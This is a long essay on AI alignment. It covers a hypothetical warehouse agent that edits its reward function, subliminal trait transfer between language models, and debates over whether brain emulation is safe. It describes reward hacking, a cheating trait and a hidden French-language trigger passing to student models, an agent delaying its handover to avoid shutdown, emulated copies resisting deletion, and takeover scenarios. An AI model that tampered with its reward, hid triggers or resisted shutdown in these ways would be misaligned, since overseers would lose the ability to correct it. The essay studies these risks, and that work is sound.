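Reading people's feelings takes computing power that the agent could use for routing parcels. The agent calculates that deleting its sympathy drive would raise its task score to 15. Without that drive, it would also work the staff so hard that their welfare would fall to −4.

| Choice | Task | Welfare | Judged by present drives | Judged by the reward received afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
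| Keep sympathy | 10 | 8 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 14 |
| Delete sympathy | 15 | −4 | 15 − 2 = 13 | 15 |

If the agent evaluates deletion using its current drives, deletion lowers its score by one point, so it refuses. After deletion, the formula would be just "reward = task", and the agent would receive 15. An agent that uses this later reward to decide would gain a point from deletion, so it goes ahead.

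As Omohundro argued, an agent that plans carefully will usually judge changes to its drives by the drives it has now. The 15 points don't motivate it, because it wants parcels and contented people.

Two kinds of agent judge an edit to their motives by the reward they would receive afterward. One has come to want reward itself, as a person might want a pleasant feeling whatever causes it. This agent may plan very well, but its goal is a high score. It has no reason to stop at removing sympathy, because it could replace the whole reward formula with an instruction to output 1,000 every week, which would eliminate both drives.

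The other kind doesn't think about the edit. It repeats whatever has brought high reward before, so it has to try an edit to find out what reward follows. Suppose it starts with the right estimate, 13, for a week without sympathy. A software fault then switches its sympathy off for a week, and it receives 15. If its estimate moves a tenth of the way towards each result, the estimate rises to 13.2. After seven such weeks the estimate passes 14, and from then on the agent prefers to have no sympathy. Builders could prevent this by stopping the critic from learning while anything has altered the reward function, but they would have to detect every alteration.

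A brain-like AGI would combine planning with learned estimates of value, as people do. The thought of suffering staff would deter it from making the edit, while the thought of more reward might attract it. Its choice would depend on the values its critic had learned to assign to each thought.

Even the careful planner refuses to delete its sympathy only by a narrow margin. If it wrongly predicts that welfare will fall to −1 instead of −4, it scores deletion at 14.5 and agrees. With these scores, the agent keeps its sympathy only if the weight on sympathy is above 5/12, or about 0.42. The agent that spent too long with its tables plans as if the weight were 0.125, so it scores keeping sympathy at 11 and deleting it at 14.5. A few weeks at the cameras could have repaired this loss, but after the deletion it is permanent because no drive is left to retrain the critic.

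### Addiction and appetite drugs

Most people who have never taken heroin don't want to start, even if they believe it would feel wonderful, because they judge it by what they care about now, such as their health, work and families. Someone who takes it repeatedly may come to want it more than any of these. Their learned values would then have changed much as the warehouse agent's did after seven weeks without sympathy.

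Addiction therefore shows that a learner with a human reward system can end up pursuing a reward at the expense of things it cares about, sometimes while wishing it could stop. It doesn't show how often a machine would do so. Many people who try addictive drugs never become addicted. These drugs also act directly on the brain's learning machinery, which an edit to a reward function doesn't have to do. And a parent with an addiction usually still loves their children, so that love competes with the desire for the drug, whereas the warehouse agent's edit would remove its sympathy altogether.

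Some people deliberately weaken one of their own drives. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, reduces hunger, and naltrexone can make drinking less pleasurable for people with alcohol problems. This is consistent with agents protecting their goals, because these patients are still judging by their present drives. They want to be healthy, or to stay alive for their families, more than they want the pleasure of eating or drinking.

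Sympathy may be quite different from hunger in this respect. People often regard an appetite as a nuisance and kindness as part of who they are. Few would want a pill that made them stop caring about their children, but no such pill exists, so nobody knows how many would take one when life was hard. Appetite also tends to return when someone stops taking semaglutide, whereas a machine that deleted its sympathy would lose its main reason to restore it.

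### Building a successor

Suppose the warehouse agent keeps its sympathy and designs a successor for faster hardware. If it judges by its present drives, it makes the same comparison as before. It values a successor with sympathy at 14 and one without at 13, so it tries to build one with sympathy.

An agent that wants reward for itself may also choose a sympathetic successor, even though it didn't choose to keep sympathy when editing its own code. The difference is that it doesn't receive its successor's reward. If the original keeps running with its old formula, it receives a reward of 14 with a sympathetic successor and 13 with an unsympathetic one. The temptation to leave out sympathy returns if the agent regards the successor as itself or expects to move into the new machine. If it expects the owners to switch it off after the handover, it has little reason to care how the successor behaves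 and a strong reason to delay the handover.

Sympathy is hard to pass on to a successor, even if the agent wants to. The number 0.5 is easy to copy, but "human welfare" is a concept that the agent learned over years, and the successor will form its own concepts. The agent could instead write down something measurable, such as the number of complaints from staff, but the successor might then keep complaints down by making it hard to complain. Motives with a clear measure, like sending parcels on time, tend to survive this kind of handover better than motives that depend on understanding people.

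Alternatively, the agent could train the successor on its own decisions and scores. The successor could pick up much of what the agent never managed to write down, but it might also pick up traits that neither the agent nor its owners meant to pass on.

### Traits that pass between language models

Researchers have used language models, which are not brain copies, to study how one AI system passes traits to another. In a 2025 study later published in *Nature*, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as naming the owl as its favourite animal. They asked it to continue lists of numbers, discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, and trained a student model on the rest. The student tended to favour owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

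*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23 to 38% of the teachers' answers, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through problems. It required the teacher and student to share a base model or to behave very similarly beforehand. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start out identical, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student further from the teacher by the teacher's own measure of error.

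Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, studied a trait closer to a motive than a liking for owls. They used a chess task that a model can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. With a fixed signal added to its internal activity, the teacher won 90.6% of its games this way. The researchers then trained three students on 100,000 of the teacher's number lists. The students attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating signal.

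The chess students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next number, which carry more information than the numbers alone. A company training a smaller model to imitate a larger one might well train on such probabilities too. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and don't claim to know how often such transfer happens in commercial training.

A rule can also pass from a teacher model to its students along with its trigger. In one experiment, a teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students were trained only on numbers, yet they answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and none that contained a man's name or no name at all. An AGI that behaved well except in some rare situation might pass that exception on to its successor.

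Reinforcement learning is closer to how a brain-like AGI would learn. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers and the scores a judge model gave them. The student still picked up a hidden trait of the judge, but this transfer disappeared when the experimenters removed the difference in reward between judges. An AGI that trained its successor by scoring the successor's behaviour could pass on a bias in the same way, without writing any examples for it to copy.

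The trait a student acquires may also differ from the teacher's. In experiments with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student could pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most studies of preferences can't show whether the student has acquired the preference or only the concept. A student that mentions owls more often may not prefer them. Likewise, a successor AGI could inherit a tendency to think about people often without caring about them.

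The effect is fragile, at least in models that outside researchers can train themselves. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they retrained the whole model. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that saves computation by leaving the original connections unchanged and training a small add-on. It also depended on the standard instructions that precede a conversation. One model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them.

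Nief and colleagues note that the original study got its most consistent results through OpenAI's training service, whose methods are not public. So it is hard to say whether a large developer's own training would show the effect. Results are mixed on whether the effect requires a shared base model. Dubiński and colleagues saw no transfer of a letter-counting skill from one model family to another, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that recent work has found transfer between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

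Vo and colleagues trained three teacher models to favour owls and followed each through ten generations of students. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on number lists from the generation before. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the untrained model never did in 300 attempts.

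The loss slowed as the chain went on, from about 14% of the remaining trait per step between generations one and five to about 7% between five and ten. The total loss over a hundred versions depends heavily on whether this rate rises or falls. But ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually vanish, and Vo and colleagues had picked two of the three teachers because most of their answers passed the filter. They also started each step from the same base model, which a real series of upgrades might not do.

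The experimenters' most worrying finding is that a test of behaviour alone, run without the standard instructions, would have missed the trait. Without those instructions, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, yet a measure of their internal activity still pointed towards the teachers' trait on every question. When they added the same internal difference to the untrained model, it mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, again without the instructions.

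Unplanned inheritance is therefore most plausible for the warehouse agent when its successor is a retrained copy of the same system, and less likely when the successor has a new design. This kind of inheritance would be a poor way to pass on sympathy deliberately, because students usually ended up with a weaker version of the trait. Researchers have also seen language models resist training that would change their values, so builders have to watch for resistance as well as unplanned drift.

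### Copying the agent and keeping the best copies

Suppose the company makes 1,000 copies of the warehouse agent. All of them would refuse to delete their sympathy, but one has lost it through a fault. Each month the owners shut down the weaker performers and copy the stronger ones, so that each copy leaves descendants in proportion to its task score. The faulty copy scores 15 and the others score 10, so its share grows by half relative to theirs every month:

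ratio of copies without sympathy to copies with it after *n* months = 1.5ⁿ / 999

After 18 months about 60% of the copies have no sympathy, and after 30 months more than 99% have none, even though no copy chose to give it up. Goal preservation doesn't prevent this, because an agent can preserve its own motives perfectly and still be replaced by one with different motives.

The motives that survive are those that raise the score owners use to choose which agents to copy. If the owners gave staff welfare the same weight as the agent does, the faulty copy would score 13 against 14 and its descendants would slowly die out. The break-even weight is again about 0.42, because the owners would make the same comparison as the agent does when it considers deletion. Competition makes it harder to give welfare this much weight, since a rival that counts only parcels will have faster warehouses. Laws,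 unions and customers can press owners to give it more.

Selection can also favour kindness if the copies depend on each other, as Waser hoped. But the copies could become very kind to one another without caring about people, who would have less and less to offer them.

Selection acts on differences between copies, so the owners could try to prevent it by comparing each copy's drives with the original's and deleting any copy that differed. This check would catch a changed number in the code but miss differences in what the copies' critics had learned at different sites. To prevent those differences, the owners would have to stop the copies from learning. The same selection pressure could act on edited copies of a person.

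### Byrnes's two dilemmas

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a similar choice between learning and stability, which he says he keeps revisiting without resolving. His "visceral reaction updating dilemma" concerns the critic and the other learned predictors, which supply the machine's gut reactions to its own thoughts. These reactions adjust to match feedback about what is good or bad, or honest or dishonest.

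If the reactions keep adjusting, new technology will eventually create situations in which the feedback is wrong. The warehouse agent's sympathy drive responds to faces, so if the staff began to wear visors that displayed a smile, the drive would reward the agent however they felt, and its critic would learn that they were always happy. If the reactions stop adjusting, they won't reflect what the machine comes to understand later. An agent that had learned to dislike the sight of someone slumped over a packing table would feel nothing about staff who later operated robots from home, even if they were just as exhausted.

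This dilemma complicates the method Byrnes leans towards for installing social drives, in which programmers find and label the machine's concepts of human feelings. They would have to decide whether to keep updating the labels. The pessimist in his imagined debate also uses the dilemma to explain why human decency might need occasional contact with other people, who would correct reactions that had begun to drift.

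His "value drift dilemma" is about values themselves, such as the belief that torture is bad. If the builders don't lock such values in, they can't predict what the machine will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they make the machine brittle and rule out moral progress. Builders in 1700, for example, might well have locked in acceptance of slavery.

Byrnes finds both options unacceptable in both dilemmas. He used to reject a plan because of one option, then reject its replacement because of the other. He now thinks he has to accept one option in each, since human societies would face the same dilemmas even if nobody built an AGI.

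He tentatively answers that some of the changes would come later, because his preferred machine, the truth-seeking adviser, would start work before the strangest technologies existed. But hard thinking can transform a machine's concepts without any new technology. To show how far this might go, he quotes the writer Wei Dai, who doubts that losing faith in God is a severe case of such a change, because a world of self, other people and matter is much like the same world with God added, but very different from a world made only of microscopic particles. This makes Herd and colleagues' example of the Christian who keeps helping the poor after losing their faith less reassuring, since it shows a value surviving a fairly small change of world view.

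Where delay isn't enough, Byrnes would mostly keep updating the reactions and not lock the values, as in people. He would trust the machine to use foresight to preserve the values important to it.

One of Byrnes's readers has pointed out a weakness in the comparison with people. Each human generation can correct the last one's mistakes, as long as the last one did nothing irreversible, but a single machine with overwhelming power might leave nobody able to correct it. Byrnes accepts that this would be an irreversible gamble and says he is looking for the least bad option.

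### Looking more than one edit ahead

Foresight about the next edit may not be enough. Suppose the warehouse agent never considers deleting its sympathy outright but turns it down in stages, and that each stage frees some computing power for parcels. Each version judges the next by its own present drives:

| Proposed version | Weight on welfare | Task | Welfare | Worth to the version deciding | Worth of staying as it is | Worth by the first version's drives |
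|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 6 | 14.2 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 13 | 2 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 15 | −4 | 14.2 | 13.4 | 13.0 |

Each version of the agent approves the next for reasons that are good by its own standards. The final version has no sympathy, a change the first version would have refused to make in one step.

A commenter on Byrnes's notes proposed countering this kind of drift by giving the machine a model of the full range of possible self-modifications, which it would consult before making any change. A machine that can predict where a series of changes will end can reject the first because the last involves torture, whereas one that simply changes itself in response to feedback has little to hold it near its starting values. With such a model, the first warehouse agent would reject version 2, or would build version 2 so that it couldn't lower the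 weight any further.

The commenter saw that this could go too far, because almost any learning removes some concept the machine started with, and a machine that refused every such loss could never improve. He thought it would need decent values to begin with and some built-in willingness to defer to people's feedback, so that it didn't rely only on its own forecast. The forecast would also be hard to make, because the first version would have to predict the choices of more capable later versions, which is much the same problem as testing them.

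In a footnote to his notes, Byrnes acknowledges that a machine could eventually undo its builders' decisions by changing itself or making successors. He thinks all his proposed plans, "if they work at all", would be reflectively stable, meaning the machine would choose to keep its motives. He adds that he may be missing something and didn't think about it very carefully.

The pride he hopes to build in gives this guess some support, because an agent that is proud of being considerate has a direct reason to object to an edit that would make it callous. Suppose a second warehouse agent treats its staff exactly as the first does but gives their welfare a weight of 0.35. Keeping its sympathy is worth 12.8 points and deleting it is worth 13.6, so the agent deletes it. If the agent also gets 2 points from its pride in being considerate, and the edit would remove them, keeping its sympathy is worth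 14.8 points and it refuses the edit.

But an agent that was proud of its efficiency would find deletion more attractive. The second agent without pride also shows that the words "if they work" have to cover what an agent does after it gets access to its own code. Until then, it runs its warehouses just as kindly as the first, so builders who checked only how it treated its staff would think their plan had worked.

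## Emulating a whole person: the safety case for and against

The builders of the warehouse agent had to decide which human motives to give it and how strong to make each one. The builders of an emulation wouldn't have to, because if they scanned a kind warehouse manager accurately enough, the model would start with her sympathy, her pride and whatever keeps the two in balance. Emulations would probably go on to build a more powerful kind of AI, so whether emulation is a safer route depends partly on what the emulated manager does next.

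### Bostrom's three possible benefits

Bostrom ranked brain-like AGI as the least safe route, but he had doubts about emulation too. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant part of his book, lists three advantages that emulation might have over AI built from scratch, along with his reservations about each.

One argument for emulation is that people would have a better idea of how an emulation will perform than how a from-scratch AI will. Psychologists have studied human beings for more than a century, and everyone has a lifetime's practice at guessing what other people will do. But that knowledge is about ordinary people, so it would be a much poorer guide to a modified emulation. Bostrom also points out that engineers can design a from-scratch AI to be easy to understand. The builders of today's language models have not done so, which makes this objection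 weaker than it was in 2014.

Emulations would also inherit human values. Bostrom worries that a copy might need to be more accurate to keep a person's values than to do a useful job. He also worries that human nature may be a poor template, because people are often not very nice. One member of the reading group suggested learning from elephants, which are intelligent but don't hunt or make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

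The last possible benefit is a slower transition. An algorithm written from scratch might run on computers that already exist in huge numbers, so its owners could go from one working copy to millions in days. Emulations might need so much computing power that little would be left to run more copies. They might also be no cleverer than people at first, only faster and more numerous. Bostrom was not convinced that either factor would slow the transition. He did not think a slower transition was entirely good, because it would give people more time to respond but also give more groups time to catch up, and he feared a world of many competing powers.

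### The case for emulation first

Eth gives more weight to the benefits. Unlike the builders of from-scratch AI, the builders of an emulation don't have to express values such as fairness in a form a machine can use, or find a way to make the machine hold the values they choose. Eth thinks small mistakes in the copy may not matter much, because brains keep working despite small disturbances. He also thinks psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. If a dangerous one got through, it would still be only one human-level mind, and none of the roughly seven billion that existed when he wrote had taken over the world. He expects the brain's tangled design to make an emulation hard to improve quickly, so people would have time to stop it.

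Eth agrees with Bostrom that from-scratch AI will eventually be more powerful than emulations, because the brain's architecture limits how far anyone can improve them. So he assumes that somebody will build from-scratch AI later, and he would like emulations of clever, ethical people to do it. They could think faster than biological researchers and provide far more examples and feedback to an AI learning human values. He argues that if such a team couldn't make from-scratch AI safe, biological researchers would have even less chance.

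In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presents joint work with Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, Salamon gives a figure for the extra time emulations could provide for safety work. Salamon says the United States was four years ahead of the next country in developing the nuclear bomb. If the leading developer of emulations had a similar lead and could run them a thousand times faster than people, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety.

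This counts only thinking time. To a mind running at that speed, an experiment that takes a computer one day would seem to take nearly three years. Salamon considers this an advantage because the emulations could watch an experimental AI closely as it ran, but they would also have to wait that long for the result of each day-long safety test. The extra centuries are very valuable if AI safety depends mostly on hard thinking, but much less so if it depends mostly on trying things out.

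A more pessimistic version of the argument also favours emulation. It assumes that emulations would make themselves more intelligent by a process like evolution, randomly varying their copies, keeping the most intelligent and repeating. Since nobody would understand the changes, their values would drift. But the copies might become intelligent enough to halt the drift before it went far, especially if they waited a long time between rounds. Or they might stop after a few rounds and use their extra intelligence to design an AI from scratch.

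On this view, AI built from scratch will most likely lead either to something close to the best possible future or to extinction, while a partly corrupted emulation could produce something in between. Such an emulation could also produce something worse than extinction, because human brains already have a capacity for malice.

The people who chose to have their brains emulated might be badly suited to it. Early scanning would probably destroy the brain, so the first volunteers would be unusually willing to take risks. Most random changes to a brain do harm, so anyone who evolved their own emulation would have to be untroubled by creating many mentally ill copies of themselves. Patience also works only if everyone with the technology exercises it, which is a reason for strict regulation or a single owner.

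### A copy good enough to sell

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom accepted that a sufficiently accurate emulation would keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he thought a cruder technique would probably work first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind".

Suppose a company scans an accountant called Ruth. The copy's customers want correct accounts, which the company can easily check, but nobody is paying to find out whether the copy would still sit up all night with a sick friend. Living people can lose decency without losing skill. For example, some people with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes do well on intelligence tests but become reckless or callous.

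Eth's argument that brains tolerate small disturbances works best for random errors. If the model of Ruth got one neuron in a hundred slightly wrong, the mistakes might largely cancel out. But a model that left out the slow effects of oxytocin because nobody had measured them well would make the same mistake everywhere, which might damage her attachments much more than her ability to do arithmetic.

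Competition would encourage shortcuts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints a 2008 blog debate about the future of AI between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, with guest posts by Shulman. Hanson expects the first successful project to make its emulation as detailed as it can afford, then try many ways to make it cheaper, checking each time that the emulation is still sane. He thinks engineers could easily reduce the cost by several orders of magnitude.

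Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save that much without understanding the brain well enough to write an AI from scratch. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed. If he is right, engineers will keep removing detail from a copy of a person until customers notice a difference. A sanity check would catch a shortcut that made Ruth hallucinate, but it could easily miss one that made her slightly less compassionate, particularly if she knew what the testers wanted to see.

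### Good people in unfamiliar conditions

Even a perfect copy would be only as ethical as the person scanned. Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average, because the public would debate whom to choose, and people who wanted to upload someone better than themselves would outnumber those who wanted someone worse. He admits that unethical people might have the means to get themselves uploaded.

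He also concedes that commercial pressure could outweigh any preference for ethical people. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an economy in which emulations do almost all the work and employers choose them for profit. Eth reports that Hanson expects these emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and sees weak evidence that they would be more trustworthy and law-abiding. Those are good traits in anyone building AI from scratch. But firms in that economy would compete so fiercely that they might treat safety measures as a luxury.

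A person chosen for her good character might not keep it in these conditions. Herd's doubt about human-like machines, that people behave well mostly among others of roughly equal strength, applies fully to emulations. So does the effect of speed. If Ruth ran a thousand times faster than her biological sister and they met once a week, Ruth would experience 19 years between meetings. Any company she had in the meantime would be other emulations, and she would care more about their approval than her sister's. The emulations' ideas of decent behaviour might change a good deal in that time.

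Shulman argued in the 2008 debate that the powerful often restrain themselves because they gain by trading with weaker people or taxing them. Once emulations can do any job for less than it costs to feed a person, that reason disappears and only altruism would restrain them. He thought even a group that took power with noble intentions might gradually start keeping the world's resources for itself.

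Hanson found this far too gloomy. He said emulations would be like any other technology that displaces competitors by costing less, that war had become rare, and that nations that expect total war help to cause it. Shulman answered that he was not arguing for war and would prefer treaties backed by inspections. Hanson's point about the rarity of war is reassuring for countries that are useful to each other, but less so for biological people who have nothing to sell and whose safety would depend on how well the emulations' altruism had lasted.

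### Selection among copies

Hanson expects emulations to become so easy to copy that wages fall to the cost of the computers that run them. Shulman asks what would happen when an emulation could no longer cover that cost. In his example, a company runs millions of copies of Alice, an expert in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob do the work more cheaply. The Alices can't pay their rent, and the company prepares to switch them all off.

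The Alices might fight, and other emulations who expected the same fate might join them. Property owners, including biological people living on their investments, could then lose everything. Or the Alices might not resist, but someone could also use emulations that obedient as an army. Shulman concludes that biological people could keep their wealth in Hanson's world only if owners had so much control over emulations that one group could also use it to take over the world.

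Hanson doubted that copies would be so loyal. He said that companies would choose whom to scan based on sanity and skills, and that anyone who has watched twins fight or ideologues split into factions should not expect copies to stay united. Shulman replied that a project could test copies for loyalty and regularly return them to a saved state before their experiences drove them apart.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how the market might favour loyalty of this kind. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A company could save a worker's state when she was at her sharpest, wake a fresh copy for every short task, and delete it afterwards, so that no copy would ever be tired or bored. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that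 take less than an hour or so.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann accepts deletion and Ben, who is just as skilled, refuses it. Ann's copies earn 2 an hour on each computer, while Ben earns 1 because he gets tired and has to sleep. As long as a computer costs less than 2 an hour to rent, someone can profit by running another copy of Ann on it. This pushes the rent towards 2, which Ben can't afford. Ann's attitude to death can therefore become the usual one without anyone editing Ben or wishing him harm.

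The market would need very few people like Ann at first. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy somewhere else. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Accepting deletion in favour of a copy who already has a separate life is a bigger step. But if one skilled person in 10,000 would agree to it, a million candidates would include 100 such people.

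This kind of selection favours devotion to the group's aims, whatever those are. A superorganism that cared about biological people could outcompete Ben as easily as one that wanted to rule them. However, its members' indifference to their own deletion could make a superorganism dangerous. Shulman imagines two countries, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would see a 90% chance of death, but members of a superorganism would see something like their normal routine of deletion and replacement, and could make new copies on the hardware they captured.

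The same indifference could help keep the peace. Shulman proposes that rival superorganisms send joint teams to inspect each other's territory for forbidden weapons or experiments. Each inspector would return to a saved state afterwards so that it couldn't take military secrets home. Copies of a few trusted minds could enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous research or protect a democratic constitution. They could also maintain a tyranny forever, because no copy would run long enough to change its mind. Shulman therefore thinks people should choose, test and bring up the earliest emulations with great care.

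Hanson replied to the paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He presented the paper as an extra argument for the Singularity Institute's view that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world, a view he had disputed with Yudkowsky. The paper's argument is rather different from Yudkowsky's, because it depends on copies staying the same and not on a sudden leap in intelligence.

### Editing and resetting

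Resetting an emulation to the same saved file every evening prevents drift, but it also prevents learning. Shulman's solution is to let one copy study a subject, then save that copy as the new template. Drift can then enter only when somebody adopts a new template. If each new template had a 1% chance of losing the original values, those values would have about a 90% chance of surviving a decade of yearly replacements, but only about a 0.5% chance if the template were replaced every week. Employers would find it hard to wait a year if their competitors retrained their workers every week.

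Saved files would offer a protection that people have never had. In the earlier example, version 12 couldn't see what was wrong with version 13 because it had the same fault. Overseers could run the unchanged first version from its file and ask it to examine version 13. Shulman suggested something like this in 2008, with previous versions testing how learning and modification had affected their successors. The first version might not understand a much cleverer successor, but it would know what the emulation originally cared about. Somebody with authority over the successor would still have to act on the first version's warning.

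Changing a brain's workings is riskier than teaching it. Shulman describes software versions of drugs, brain surgery and genetic changes. He expects most trials to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive. The developers would then keep the successes and delete the rest, without knowing why the successful edits worked. A conscientious emulation might agree to an edit that reduces her anxiety so that she can concentrate, and lose some of her guilt as well. She might not notice the loss, because guilt is part of why she would have checked for side effects.

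Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Yudkowsky lists among the dangers of emulation "lots of smart people that seemed nice at first all slowly going insane". A careful team could refuse an edit that raised productivity but carried some risk of madness or altered values. But Shulman argues that under the competition Hanson expects, a team that refused might no longer be able to afford its computers, and the risky edit would spread.

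Many of these safeguards treat emulations as disposable. If an accurate emulation is conscious, testing a copy to destruction kills someone, and a failed edit may leave someone in torment until the developers notice. Yudkowsky raised this objection against Hanson's search for cheaper emulations. Hanson saw nothing obviously unethical about experimenting on a willing volunteer, and he would like emulations to have their freedom and rent their own hardware. Salamon accepts that moral objections might rule out the most controlled arrangements. Developers would therefore have to give up some of their safety methods to respect emulations' interests, and the emulations would have good reason to rebel if developers ignored those interests.

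### The second transition

Bostrom thought emulation would probably make the first step to machine intelligence less dangerous, but that a second step, to from-scratch AI, would probably follow. People who started with emulation would then have to survive both steps, instead of only the dangers of from-scratch AI.

Suppose that AI built directly has a 30% chance of ending in disaster. Suppose that emulation carries a 10% risk, and that emulations then build AI with a 20% risk. The chance of getting through both steps is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the total risk is 28%, slightly better than building AI directly. If the emulations reduce the risk of AI only to 25%, the chance of getting through is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The total risk is then 32.5%, and emulation has made things worse. In general:

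total risk = 1 − (1 − risk of emulation) × (1 − later risk of AI)

With these numbers, emulation first is safer only if the emulations bring the risk of AI below 22.2%. How hard that is depends on how dangerous AI would have been without them:

| Risk of AI built directly | Risk of emulation | Later risk of AI must be below | Cut the emulations must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 5.6% | 63% |
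| 30% | 10% | 22.2% | 26% |
| 60% | 10% | 55.6% | 7% |

Developing emulation first adds a risk of its own. Someone who thinks AI built directly would probably go well has little reason to accept that risk, because emulations would have to remove most of an already small danger to make up for it. For someone who thinks AI would probably go badly, removing a small part of the danger is enough. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom similarly holds that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who are pessimistic about biological humans' chances of learning to control AI.

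The summary gives several reasons why the second step might be safer than building AI directly. A new AI would have less of an advantage over emulations than over biological people, because emulations would already be fast and numerous. It should be easier to control if its overseers are closer to it in ability. Emulations who had become cleverer than people might also understand the problem better. And the group that developed emulation first might have a long enough lead to work on AI without much interference. Eth adds that emulations might recognise the dangers of brain-like AGI and go straight to from-scratch AI, since they would think so fast that they would lose little time by waiting for it.

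All of this assumes that the emulations still want what the people they came from wanted. Suppose the second step carries a 15% risk if their values have lasted and a 60% risk if they have drifted. If the chance of drift is one in ten, the average risk of the second step is 19.5% and the total for both steps is about 28%. If the chance of drift is one in four, the total is about 34%. A project that edits its emulations heavily to make them better at safety research could therefore add more risk than it removes.

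The emulations might also decide never to build from-scratch AI. Salamon mentions a permanent halt to research as a possibility. In the example where the second step carries a 25% risk, a 30% chance that they would stop for good reduces the total risk from 32.5% to about 26%, if stopping brings no new danger. But a ban would have to hold everywhere and indefinitely, and the obvious way to enforce it is with Shulman's incorruptible inspectors, who could also enforce a dictatorship.

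These calculations leave out the possibility that emulation research would produce brain-like AGI first. They also assume that emulation can arrive before AI built directly. Rapid progress in language models has made that assumption less plausible.

### Asking an AGI to invent emulation

Some of Byrnes's colleagues have suggested building a brain-like AGI first, giving it the single engineering job of making emulation work, and then relying on emulated people. Byrnes argues against this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He assumes that the AGI already exists and rivals are close behind, but nobody has scanned a human brain in enough detail to emulate it.

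The AGI would have to invent the scanning technology before the rivals caught up. Byrnes can see this working only if the AGI makes radical advances in biotechnology or nanotechnology and designs tiny injectable robots. The robots would have to enter a person's brain, record trillions of synapses and send the data to a computer. He considers this a long shot even for a superintelligence.

Even after the scan, Byrnes expects getting an emulation running to be slow and difficult, although the builders would already understand how the brain produces intelligence from having built a brain-like AGI. Making sure that the emulation's personality didn't change dangerously over the following months or years would be harder still. Rivals would not wait for the result. Working emulations would also have enormous power over everyone else and face new technologies that no human conscience had ever dealt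 with, so some of the worries about brain-like AGI would apply to them too.

His last reason would hold even if there were plenty of time. An AGI that could invent such robots could also do great harm with them, so its builders would need to give it trustworthy motives before it started. Byrnes thinks that would be no easier than building the truth-seeking adviser he favours, which could recommend emulation if it turned out to be a good plan or suggest a better one.

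The objection about time depends on how close the rivals are. With a ten-year lead, a developer might reasonably try to have an AGI invent emulation, though the problem of the AGI's motives would remain. Byrnes thinks people should develop brain scanning themselves before anyone invents brain-like AGI.

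## How far brain emulation has come, and what it might speed up

Nobody has yet emulated the brain of any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. Researchers have become much better at mapping brains since Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* in 2008. But an emulation needs more than a map, and the same research could help somebody build a brain-like AGI before anyone builds an emulation.

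### What an emulation needs

As Eth describes the 2008 plan, many automated microscopes would scan a preserved brain in parallel. Experiments on living cells would show how the parts behave, and researchers would refine a model until it matched the results.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, review progress since then. They distinguish an emulation, which produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original brain, from a simulation, which only has to produce the right behaviour. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. Similarly, a simulation of a kind person could produce kind words without having whatever made her kind.

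An emulation first needs a connectome, a map of every neuron and the synapses that connect them. Researchers slice a chemically preserved brain into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading.

An emulation also needs the properties of each cell and synapse. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but reveal little about the chemicals and receptors that determine what each connection does. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that fine detail is visible under an ordinary light microscope, and it can preserve labels for particular proteins.

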